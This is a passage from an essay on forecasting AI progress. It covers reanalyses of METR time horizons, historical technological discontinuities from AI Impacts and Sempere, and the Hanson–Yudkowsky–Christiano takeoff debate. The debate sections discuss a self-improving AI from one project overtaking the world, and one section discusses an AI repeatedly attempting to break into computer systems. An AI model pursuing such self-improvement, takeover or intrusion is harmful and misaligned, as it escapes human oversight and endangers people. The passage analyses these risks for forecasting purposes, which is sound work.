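The same question arises for METR's time horizons. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026 and re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that it never fall. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, which is why the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is so easy.

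In the extreme case, if all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard, raising an AI's success rate on them from 49% to 51% would increase its horizon fifteenfold, from 2 minutes to 30.

There is good reason to prefer the flexible curve. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted the AIs' success on them from the rest, and the flexible curve was more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures they used. The estimated horizons changed most for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

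But the six-year climb remains after the change. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption had in effect removed the flat stretch, so its chart measures ability better than it measures minutes. The more accurate time horizon should rise quickly through the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

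Nobody knows the curve's shape beyond METR's longest tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. Another flat stretch among week-long tasks would make modest progress look like a leap, and a steep one would make steady progress look like a plateau.

### How large was Cotra's surprise?

The model whose 12-hour time horizon surprised Cotra was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much that estimate depended on a few tasks and on the choice of curve.

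About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from four tasks in which an AI has to optimise machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of its attempts at them, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

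The old trend pointed to about six and a half hours, so the private tasks alone would have given Cotra little reason to be surprised. On those tasks, the discontinuity shrinks from almost six months of progress to less than one month. Opus 4.6 had probably made a real leap at one kind of work and stayed near the trend elsewhere, and METR's average made this look like a large general jump because so few of its tasks were hard enough to tell the best models apart.

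The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon *fell* to nine hours. METR's curve has a single slope for each AI, so a few careless failures on easy tasks make the whole curve gentler. Removing those failures makes it steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

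The human times add further error. METR estimates that 80% of its timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

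### What the shape of a chart can show

Anyone can make a rising series straight by re-spacing the marks on its scale. Suppose a series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 128, 256, 512. If someone decides that the step from 8 to 128 represents the same gain in ability as the step from 4 to 8, the jump disappears. They could also create a jump between 4 and 8 by stretching that part of the scale. A claim that progress jumped in a single series of scores therefore depends on the scale, and it is meaningful only if people had a reason for choosing that scale before they saw the data.

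A smooth chart therefore doesn't show that the process behind it was smooth. It may average over forty abrupt changes, or connect two releases and hide a jump between them. It also doesn't determine what comes next. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four different trends to METR's results and found that all four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

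A steep chart is equally weak evidence for a jump, because steady gains look steep in the middle of a percentage scale, under all-or-nothing scoring, and when many tasks are about equally hard. The evidence is much stronger if the rise also appears when testers give partial credit, on tests with different kinds of questions, and in comparison with older models that have taken the same new tests. Even then, the tests need to be separate, because two measures built on the same four tasks will both show any false jump those tasks produce.

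### Measures for a practical threshold

Sharp thresholds still matter. A bank that needs ten-digit account numbers can't use a model that gets only nine digits right, so whole-answer accuracy is the score that matters to the bank. Per-digit accuracy is still useful for predicting when the model will reach the threshold. To get 90% of whole answers right, the model must get about 99% of digits right, and a forecaster can extend the trend in per-digit accuracy to estimate when it will. However, a small uncertainty about digits becomes a large one about whole answers. If she forecasts per-digit accuracy of 95%, give or take three points, the range for whole answers is 43% to 82%.

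AI work often requires a higher success rate than the 50% used for the usual time horizon. In February 2026, when the longest of these horizons were already several hours, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) warns that it is not a fully independent estimate. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so an AI that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

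Someone who needs 99% reliability would do better to test for it directly, at the task length she cares about. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent attempts without a failure.

Some dangers require only one success. An AI that breaks into a computer system in 1% of its attempts would look harmless on a chart of average scores, but over 100 independent attempts it has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Repeated attempts add less if they fail for the same reason, and the many unanimous results in METR's data suggest that they often do. A forecaster worried about such attacks should measure success over many attempts, because an AI may become dangerous while its average score is still close to zero.

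## How often past technologies jumped

The record of AI progress is too short to show how often jumps happen, so forecasters can get a better estimate from the longer history of other technologies. The largest search of that history for jumps is the AI Impacts investigation, which supplied the usual definition of a discontinuity.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts began by asking people on Facebook and Quora for examples of abrupt technological progress. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, it offered $50 to $500 for a strong case. Its researchers also searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They collected about ninety suggestions, but AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports that about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

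For each technology they studied, the researchers looked for a measure with a usable history, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They assumed that past progress was linear or exponential unless the data clearly had another shape, and calculated the average rate between two earlier points. Then they counted how many years early each new point had arrived. This count subtracts the years that have passed, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a discontinuity.

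The last step was to judge by eye which discontinuities were robust, meaning clear departures from an established trend. The book production data, for example, have one point per century for most of the period they cover, so a point a hundred years ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising.

By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. The researchers counted 88 discontinuities but judged only 20 robust. Fourteen of the robust ones exceeded a hundred years of progress. Those 14 came from ten events, because some events caused discontinuities in several trends.

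| Event | Measure | Discontinuity, in years | New record as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | 4.8 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 32 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | 5 to 6 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | 78 |
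| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 4.1 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | 2,400 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | 35 |
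| YBCO, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | 2.7 |

Some of these jumps have dull explanations. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that the *Great Eastern* was built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good, and that the Paris Gun's designers sacrificed accuracy and payload to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Three other cases are more useful to a forecaster because the reason for the jump is clearer.

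### A new source of energy

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about eleven centuries, chemists raised this figure from 0.5 for early gunpowder to 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942, doubling it roughly every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, rated about 4,500, a little over eleven doublings above the 1942 figure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* therefore equates the jump to 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

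Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons why nuclear weapons were such a large jump over earlier explosives. The first is that nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. This doesn't fully explain the jump, because the first nuclear weapons could have been very inefficient, just as the first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary ones were only a little faster and then kept improving. The second reason is that a chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of material, the *critical mass*, so Grace concludes that a bomb only slightly better than TNT wasn't an option.

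Even the American Davy Crockett, which a commenter cited to object that weak nuclear weapons exist, was around 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and had the power of about ten tons of TNT.

A forecaster who tracked explosive power per dollar would probably have seen no jump in 1945 either. AI Impacts estimates, from poor data, that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton.

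### A faster-improving rival

Passenger liners had gained about 0.22 knots a year since 1841, and the record in 1909 was 26 knots. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic at 106 knots. At the old rate, that 80-knot gain would have taken 361 years. It took ten, so the discontinuity was 351 years.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, although planes had improved steadily in both speed and range since 1903. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best liner in 1909, but only for a few hundred feet. Gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across, so the first flight to do so added sixteen years of gains to the record at once.

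The intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is an even clearer case, because its range depends on its speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. At the best angle, and ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it travels a distance

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $v$ is its launch speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must start at about 5,000 metres a second, which gives a speed over the ground of about 6,900 knots. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' series was 288 knots, by a plane in 1945. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic therefore had to beat the record by a factor of more than twenty. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* makes the same point in reverse: a missile slow enough to keep the discontinuity below 100 years would have come down within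 300 kilometres.

Grace argues that someone watching rockets could plausibly have predicted this jump. In 1944, Germany's V-2 rocket flew about 200 miles and was already much faster than any plane. Crossing the ocean required eight times that range, which by the formula meant a little under three times the speed. In 1945, a forecaster who extended the record for Atlantic crossings would have predicted about 500 knots for 1957. Someone who followed rockets would have predicted several thousand knots as soon as a rocket could cross the ocean, though they wouldn't have known when that would be.

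This is the best evidence in the collection that a jump can be foreseeable even when the trend doesn't show it. But the prediction was made sixty years after the fact, by someone who already knew that rockets were the competing technology to watch.

### A jump that opens a faster trend

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The record temperature rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 kelvin in 1973, and physicists' best theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30. In 1986 two physicists found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of only 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, and not a robust one, but it led researchers to try similar ceramics. The next year one of these, YBCO, reached 93 kelvin, and by 1988 related materials had reached about 125.

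In this case the earlier trend gave no sign of the coming jump, but the modest surprise of 1986 did. That surprise contradicted the theory that explained why progress had been slow, so a physicist had reason to take it more seriously than its size alone warranted.

### Famous inventions without a jump

Many celebrated inventions did not cause discontinuities. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before doctors used penicillin widely, and the previous drug already worked, though it was horrible to take. According to AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress*, the Haber process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, had a large effect through a moderate gain in efficiency over a long period. Particle accelerators and long-distance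 telecommunications also improved fairly smoothly.

The two AI trends in the collection had no large jumps either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity of more than ten years' worth of progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. One jump stood out, in 2008, and it was equivalent to four years of progress. The programs' inner workings changed a great deal, but Adrien (2024) reports that the top rating was still on the old straight line and that LC0, which plays with a neural network, was within four points of Stockfish.

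AlexNet is weaker evidence for smoothness. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition and set off the boom in deep learning. The winning error rate was about 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At 2.4 points a year, that is almost four years of progress in one, a discontinuity of about three years. But even a perfect score would have been a discontinuity of slightly less than ten years, so AlexNet could not have reached the ten-year threshold on this scale. AI Impacts also found a discontinuity of less than ten years using the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such limit, but all of these estimates rest on a trend from only two years of results.

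Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are closer to measures of overall performance than to ship size, so they probably belong with the smoother group.

### Three base rates and ten years of AI

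Grace gives three rates for large, robust discontinuities. Trends averaged one per 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year. These discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points and contributed 14% of all progress, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Here is what each rate would imply for a single measure of AI progress over the next ten years.

| Base rate | Assumption about AI | Implication for ten years |
|---|---|---|
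| 0.1% a year | None needed | 1% chance of a jump |
| 1.4% of new data points | One new record a year | 13% chance |
| 1.4% of new data points | Four new records a year | 43% chance |
| 1.4% of new data points | One new record a month | 82% chance |
| 16% of logarithmic progress | Smooth doubling every 196 days | Jumps add 3.5 doublings, on average, to 18.6 smooth ones |

The first two rates agree only if a new record arrives about every fourteen years, which is close to the pace of record bridge spans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. AI developers set several records a year. Splitting a year's progress into twelve releases instead of one doesn't create twelve times as many breakthroughs, so 82% is far too high. But the 1% figure applies to AI only if a year of AI research offers no more chances for a breakthrough than a year of bridge-building, which is hard to believe.

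The third rate is close to the first. At one doubling every 196 days, a century of progress is 186 doublings. If jumps of at least that size add 3.5 doublings on average over ten years, the chance of one in that period is at most about 2%.

However, 186 doublings would take a 12-hour time horizon far beyond the age of the universe. A jump that large will never happen on METR's chart, so the 1% and 2% are chances of an impossible event, and a century of progress is the wrong unit for measuring jumps in a field this fast.

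Six of the ten events in the table multiplied the old record by six or less (last column). They count as centuries of progress only because the old records had been rising so slowly. At METR's doubling time, the same multiples would take between six and 17 months. The result that surprised Cotra was about 1.8 times the trend value, nearly as large a multiple as the George Washington Bridge's, though much of the gap came from a few tasks.

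Whether a forecaster should allow for jumps depends on which rate she believes. The 2% allowance in the example is worth making if a leap of three doublings comes at least once in 600 releases. If the 1.4% rate is five times too high because of the way AI Impacts chose its cases, there is still one jump in about 360 new data points, which is often enough. If the 0.1% a year is right and a model comes out every month, there is one jump in 12,000 releases, which is too rare. This comparison is rough because neither rate counts leaps of exactly that size, but whether jumps are counted per data point or per year matters much more here than any error in the data.

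### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped, so it considers its figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Some errors make the figures too low, however, because the researchers often had data for only part of a technology's history. The 0.1% figure averages the rates of individual trends. When AI Impacts instead pooled the years of all its trends, it got about 0.02%, mainly because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data.

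The researchers relied heavily on judgement, setting aside 68 of the 88 discontinuities as not robust. Grace would be surprised if more careful work added or removed more than three of the ten main events. Losing three would cut the base rates by roughly a third, which is small compared with the gap between 1% and 82%.

A more serious challenge is that the jumps in ship size shrink or vanish if the earlier trend is treated as a hyperbola. But a curve that makes a jump disappear is not necessarily the one a forecaster should have used. This hyperbola rose towards infinity in the late 1860s, whereas on many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A forecaster who used it in 1858 would have found the *Great Eastern* unsurprising and then made absurd predictions for the following decade.

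The forecaster Nuño Sempere checked some of this independently. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* gives the *Great Eastern* a much smaller gap, about 40 years, because it uses length instead of weight or tonnage and counts the years until a longer ship appeared. It also finds that a record-breaking flight around the world in 1931 was a discontinuity of 11 years if progress is measured in days saved and 40.5 years if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures are one year and 27.5 years.

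### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) avoids much of the selection problem. Sempere took fifty technologies from a list on Wikipedia whose editors had not been thinking about jumps. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He judged the discontinuity to be big in 12 of the fifty (24%).

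To compare this with AI Impacts' results, he guessed that a third of the big discontinuities were large and robust. That gives four in fifty, which he rounded to 10%. Excluding printing, the big discontinuities came on average 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies. He converted this to a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate.

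The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the guessed figure of one third. A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that the group had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies, which allows a small check on that figure. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. Three in seven is compatible with one third, but seven cases are too few to establish much.

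Sempere also counted a wider range of things. The database lists the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity because they were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers. AI Impacts tracked aircraft speed from 1903 to 1976 and found only one discontinuity of more than ten years of progress, in 1956. Both can be right, since Sempere's entry is about whether people could fly, while AI Impacts measured how fast they flew.

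Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance that it ever has a large and robust discontinuity and, if it does, perhaps a 2% chance of one each year. That comes to about 5.5% over ten years, compared with 1% for an ordinary technology. He gave GPT-3 as one possible reason for the increase, but admitted that he hadn't made it in a principled way. Commenters objected that GPT-3 had followed a known scaling law. One added that even a secret government project with ten thousand times the usual budget would have put AI just under four years ahead of its trend in computing power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for putting AI above the base rate, though it treats the question as open.

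Nobody seems to have repeated the full investigation with measured data and randomly chosen trends. Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies comes closest to a test on less selected data, and there the breaks in cost were too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. Costs may change more smoothly than records, as they seem to have done for the atomic bomb.

*Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), by the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, described a similar pattern much earlier. It found that rare breakthroughs interrupted long periods of small improvements in the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries over several decades. New companies tended to introduce the breakthroughs that made existing skills obsolete, while established companies tended to introduce those that built on existing skills. Three industries are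 too few to establish a base rate, but the finding fits the Atlantic crossing, where shipbuilders' records contained no sign that the plane was coming.

### What came after the jumps

Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. This means that 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity changed pace sharply at one, while at most one of the other 18 trends changed pace sharply at all. Grace infers that a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

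AI Impacts' method can record a discontinuity when a trend gets steeper without any jump. Suppose a measure has been rising by one unit a year, the rate suddenly increases to 20, and the next data point comes a year later. That point represents 20 years of progress at the old rate, so AI Impacts would record a discontinuity of 19 years. With one data point a year, the method will record a discontinuity of over ten years whenever the pace rises more than elevenfold. Aircraft speeds may be an example. In 1956, a new British jet was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the average gain rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year.

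Some jumps were followed by long stalls. After Djoser's pyramid, Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The first transatlantic telegraph broke after about a month, and the second took another eight years. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore assign more probability to both a stall and faster progress.

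The temperature record for superconductors rose quickly after its jump, then stalled. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a pace of 5.7 kelvin a year after the jump, but this seems to depend on a 2015 material that works only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record climbed from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 133 in 1993, or 14 a year. That record then stood for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory, until researchers in Texas raised it to 151 kelvin, as Sabine's Newsletter reports. A forecaster who extended the 1986 to 1993 trend would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 2005.

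## Why AI progress might be gradual or abrupt

A base rate of jumps in past technologies averages over pyramids, telegraphs and missiles, so a forecaster can't use it alone to judge whether AI is more prone to jumps than they were. She also needs to know what could make AI progress smooth or sudden. People have argued about this since at least 2008, and most of them accept the same history but disagree about which parts of it resemble the invention of very capable AI.

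### Many small innovations

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI. He thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself and quickly overtook the rest of the world.

Hanson thought no project could get that far ahead. He argued that being good at many things takes many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, each of which adds little by itself, and that companies buy and copy these from one another. If both premises hold, the whole field improves together in small steps.

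Hanson's argument relies on averaging. Suppose progress comes from innovations of equal size that arrive at random. With 100 a year, a typical year differs from the average by about 10%, and with four a year it differs by about 50%. But if one innovation is worth as much as the other 99 combined, the year it arrives will stand out. The argument therefore requires innovations to be similar in size as well as numerous.

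He did not expect the pace to stay constant. Farming and then industry had made economic growth far faster, and he thought intelligent machines could speed it up a third time, until the world economy doubled within weeks or months. This would be an enormous slope change, but many companies would share in the growth.

Yudkowsky later cited two AI systems as evidence against Hanson's view. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, after what Yudkowsky considered a break in the trend. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text but could do many different tasks, whereas Hanson's view suggested that each task would need a separate program. The researcher Carl Shulman objected more mildly that in real technology markets, the leader is often months or a few years ahead, and one company often dominates. Such markets are less equal than Hanson assumed, but still far from one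 project overtaking the world.

### A slightly worse version first

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a different argument for gradual progress:

1. It is usually easier to build an AI that does something slightly worse than to build one that does it well.
2. The slightly worse AI is almost as useful.
3. Many people are competing to build useful AI.
4. So somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and AI will have very large effects before it has overwhelming ones.

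Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output, which currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He expected output to double within some four-year period, growing by about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year.

He called this a slow takeoff, but it would be slow only by comparison. If each doubling took half as long as the last, successive doublings could take 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8 years, and so on. This series meets his test, yet the 3.1-year doubling would begin only about six years before output became infinite.

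Christiano expected AI progress to become smoother as the industry grew, because in a crowded field someone has usually found the large, easy improvements already. He therefore did not think the Wright brothers were a good guide to AI, since few people were trying to build planes in 1903 and the first ones were worth little. He made a similar point about Go, where individual programmers had set the standard until DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He judged the resulting jump to be worth only a few years of progress. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

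Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in a written conversation that MIRI later published. He mainly attacked the premise that a slightly worse version of a technology is almost as useful. He pointed out that Bitcoin had no predecessor with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started in Chicago in 1942, an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite stood in the same squash court and produced no useful power. People can always find a predecessor afterwards, but it may not have had a comparable effect.

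He also doubted that competitors know where to look. Companies were spending billions on software when a fairly small team built AlphaGo. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term *secret* for valuable knowledge that few people have, and thought there might be secrets on the path to very capable AI.

Yudkowsky's examples are real, but he picked them because they were striking. Christiano answered that batteries, solar panels and most AI benchmarks improve unremarkably year after year, and that any forecasting method has to get those right too. He agreed that better methods replace old ones, but thought they usually start out worse, as cars did before they replaced horses. He could accept the Atlantic crossing as an exception, since a plane had to fly the whole distance to count.

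### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's nuclear example involves a threshold as well as a missing predecessor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next generation, so one neutron becomes $k^n$ after $n$ generations. If $k$ is 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If $k$ is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. A 0.2% increase in $k$ is therefore enough to turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

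He argues that AI may have a similar threshold. If some ability reinforces itself, as self-improvement might, AI could get steadily better until a tiny further gain produced a different kind of effect.

A threshold need not come as a surprise. In a nuclear pile below the threshold, each neutron produces on average $k$ new ones, where $k$ is less than 1. Each neutron that enters the pile therefore leads to a total of $1/(1-k)$ neutrons before the chain dies out. That is 10 when $k$ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The total grows faster and faster as $k$ approaches 1, but its reciprocal, $1-k$, falls steadily towards zero and can be extrapolated to predict when the pile will reach the threshold. Enrico Fermi and his team did roughly this in Chicago, and predicted which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining.

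So extrapolation can predict a threshold if the forecaster measures the right quantity. Fermi knew what to measure because he had a theory of chain reactions. AI forecasters have no agreed equivalent of $k$, so their charts could stay smooth up to a threshold without showing that it was near.

### Missing pieces

Some systems work only when complete. If a job requires five abilities and an AI has four, adding the fifth can take the AI from useless to useful, even though that step was only a fraction of the work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the extreme version, in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

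Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that starts working only when its builders learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects, but he thought it was rare at the frontier because the leading teams already use the known techniques. Most products can also work without a given component, though less well, so they improve as developers add each one.

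They then discussed the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano did not think it had caused a large jump on charts of performance against model size. Yudkowsky replied that a decisive new method might also look ordinary on existing tests while improving much faster with scale on tasks that few people were measuring. If he is right, smooth progress on benchmarks is weak evidence that no such method has arrived, but his view becomes harder to test.

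### Unused computing power

Shulman and the philosopher Anders Sandberg described another route to a jump, often called a *hardware overhang*. Suppose a new method matches the best existing AI using 1% of the available computing power. Its owner can immediately train a model with 100 times as much computation, or run 100 copies.

The size of the jump depends on how much the error falls with extra computation. Under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, using 100 times as much computation cuts the error by 21%. A new method with an exponent of 0.2 would cut it by 60%.

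The overhang argument for abrupt progress depends mostly on how likely a far more efficient method is, and less on how many chips are idle. AI companies already use most of the computing power they can afford, but a method that is 100 times as efficient would create an overhang even if every chip were busy. However, companies tend to try new methods on a small scale first, which gives at least the people inside the company some warning.

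The same reasoning applies to written knowledge. An AI that suddenly became able to learn from books as well as a good student could draw on centuries of other people's work. Language models have already trained on much of that text, so the trend includes some of the gain.

### Apes and humans

A chimpanzee's brain has about 28 billion neurons and a human's about 86 billion. They are similar in design, and the two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Neuron counts can't be the whole explanation, since an African elephant has about 250 billion. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

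1. Evolution changes brains through small modifications.
2. A modest number of them turned an ape into an animal that can learn physics, which none of its ancestors had needed.
3. So a small change to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do in many fields at once.
4. A small change to the design of an AI might do the same.

Christiano replied that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for technological skill. An ability that contributed little to survival or reproduction could go undeveloped for millions of years and then improve quickly once it began to matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department, then set one up and saw its sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI developers have wanted useful AI all along, so they are less likely to have neglected an improvement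 that large.

Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Human brains differ only slightly in design from chimpanzee brains but work across far more fields. He argued that because such a small design change can have this effect, AI developers could find one too.

Another reply is that the cause was culture. Human brains may have improved only enough for people to pass on slightly more knowledge than they lost, after which knowledge accumulated over many generations. This weakens the analogy with AI, which has had human culture to learn from since the beginning. But there would still have been a threshold, where a small improvement in passing on knowledge had enormous effects.

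The rise of humans is good evidence that modest changes to a mind can make it much more capable. But it is only one case, so it can't show how often this happens. Christiano estimates that the human takeoff lasted a few hundred thousand years, which is brief for evolution, but an AI takeoff that long would give forecasters plenty of warning.

### The labels of 2021

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also took part in the MIRI conversations, called the two camps "catastrophists" and "gradualists". Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described them more usefully. In Soares's account, Christiano thought researchers already had nearly all the basic insights they needed and the rest was painstaking scaling. AlexNet had already been AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' plane. Yudkowsky thought large insights were still missing, and that progress would be quick once somebody found them.

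The geologists' labels fit this dispute only loosely. Cuvier thought the causes of the old upheavals no longer operated. Yudkowsky points to the rise of human intelligence and expects intelligence to rise again, much faster. He is closer to Murchison, who explained the past by known kinds of processes acting far more intensely than they do now.

### A bomb forecast in 1800

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, proposed a thought experiment closer to the real disagreement. Suppose an alien announces in 1800 that new physics will one day allow a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city. How likely is the first such bomb to destroy the whole Earth? Bensinger thought the history of boats and buildings was almost worthless for answering this, and that even rough reasoning about the physics would be more informative.

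Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, preferred to start from the historical record. If one technology in twenty had produced a comparably drastic change, he would start at 5% and adjust as far as the details justified. "Totally new physics" would raise his estimate for the atomic bomb, but he knew of no equivalent for AI.

Sempere objected that 5% was too low, since he had judged 12 of the 50 technologies he examined to have had a big discontinuity. Shah replied that a jump around human-level AI is less likely than a jump at some point in AI's history. He added that sixty years of research should already have used up some of the easy gains.

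Bayes' rule shows how much a detail should change a forecast. If a forecaster gives an abrupt jump a 5% probability, the odds are 1 to 19. If she then learns something that is ten times as likely when a jump is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%. If it is only twice as likely, the probability rises to about 10%. Hearing only that a jump is possible should leave her at 5%, because she had already allowed for that.

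Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a practical reason for being this strict. Many start-ups promise plausible-sounding breakthroughs that no known law of physics forbids. He couldn't see how to assign Yudkowsky's kind of jump a probability above 5% on those grounds without doing the same for countless start-ups that would fail.

A reader of the conversations suggested what a specific reason might have looked like for nuclear weapons. By 1870, Kelvin had calculated that known energy sources could not have kept the Sun hot for as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. If the geologists were right, the Sun had an unknown energy source much more powerful than any chemical reaction. A forecaster who accepted this couldn't have designed a bomb or predicted when one would be built, but she would have had good reason to think that an explosive using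 the new source would be far more powerful than dynamite.

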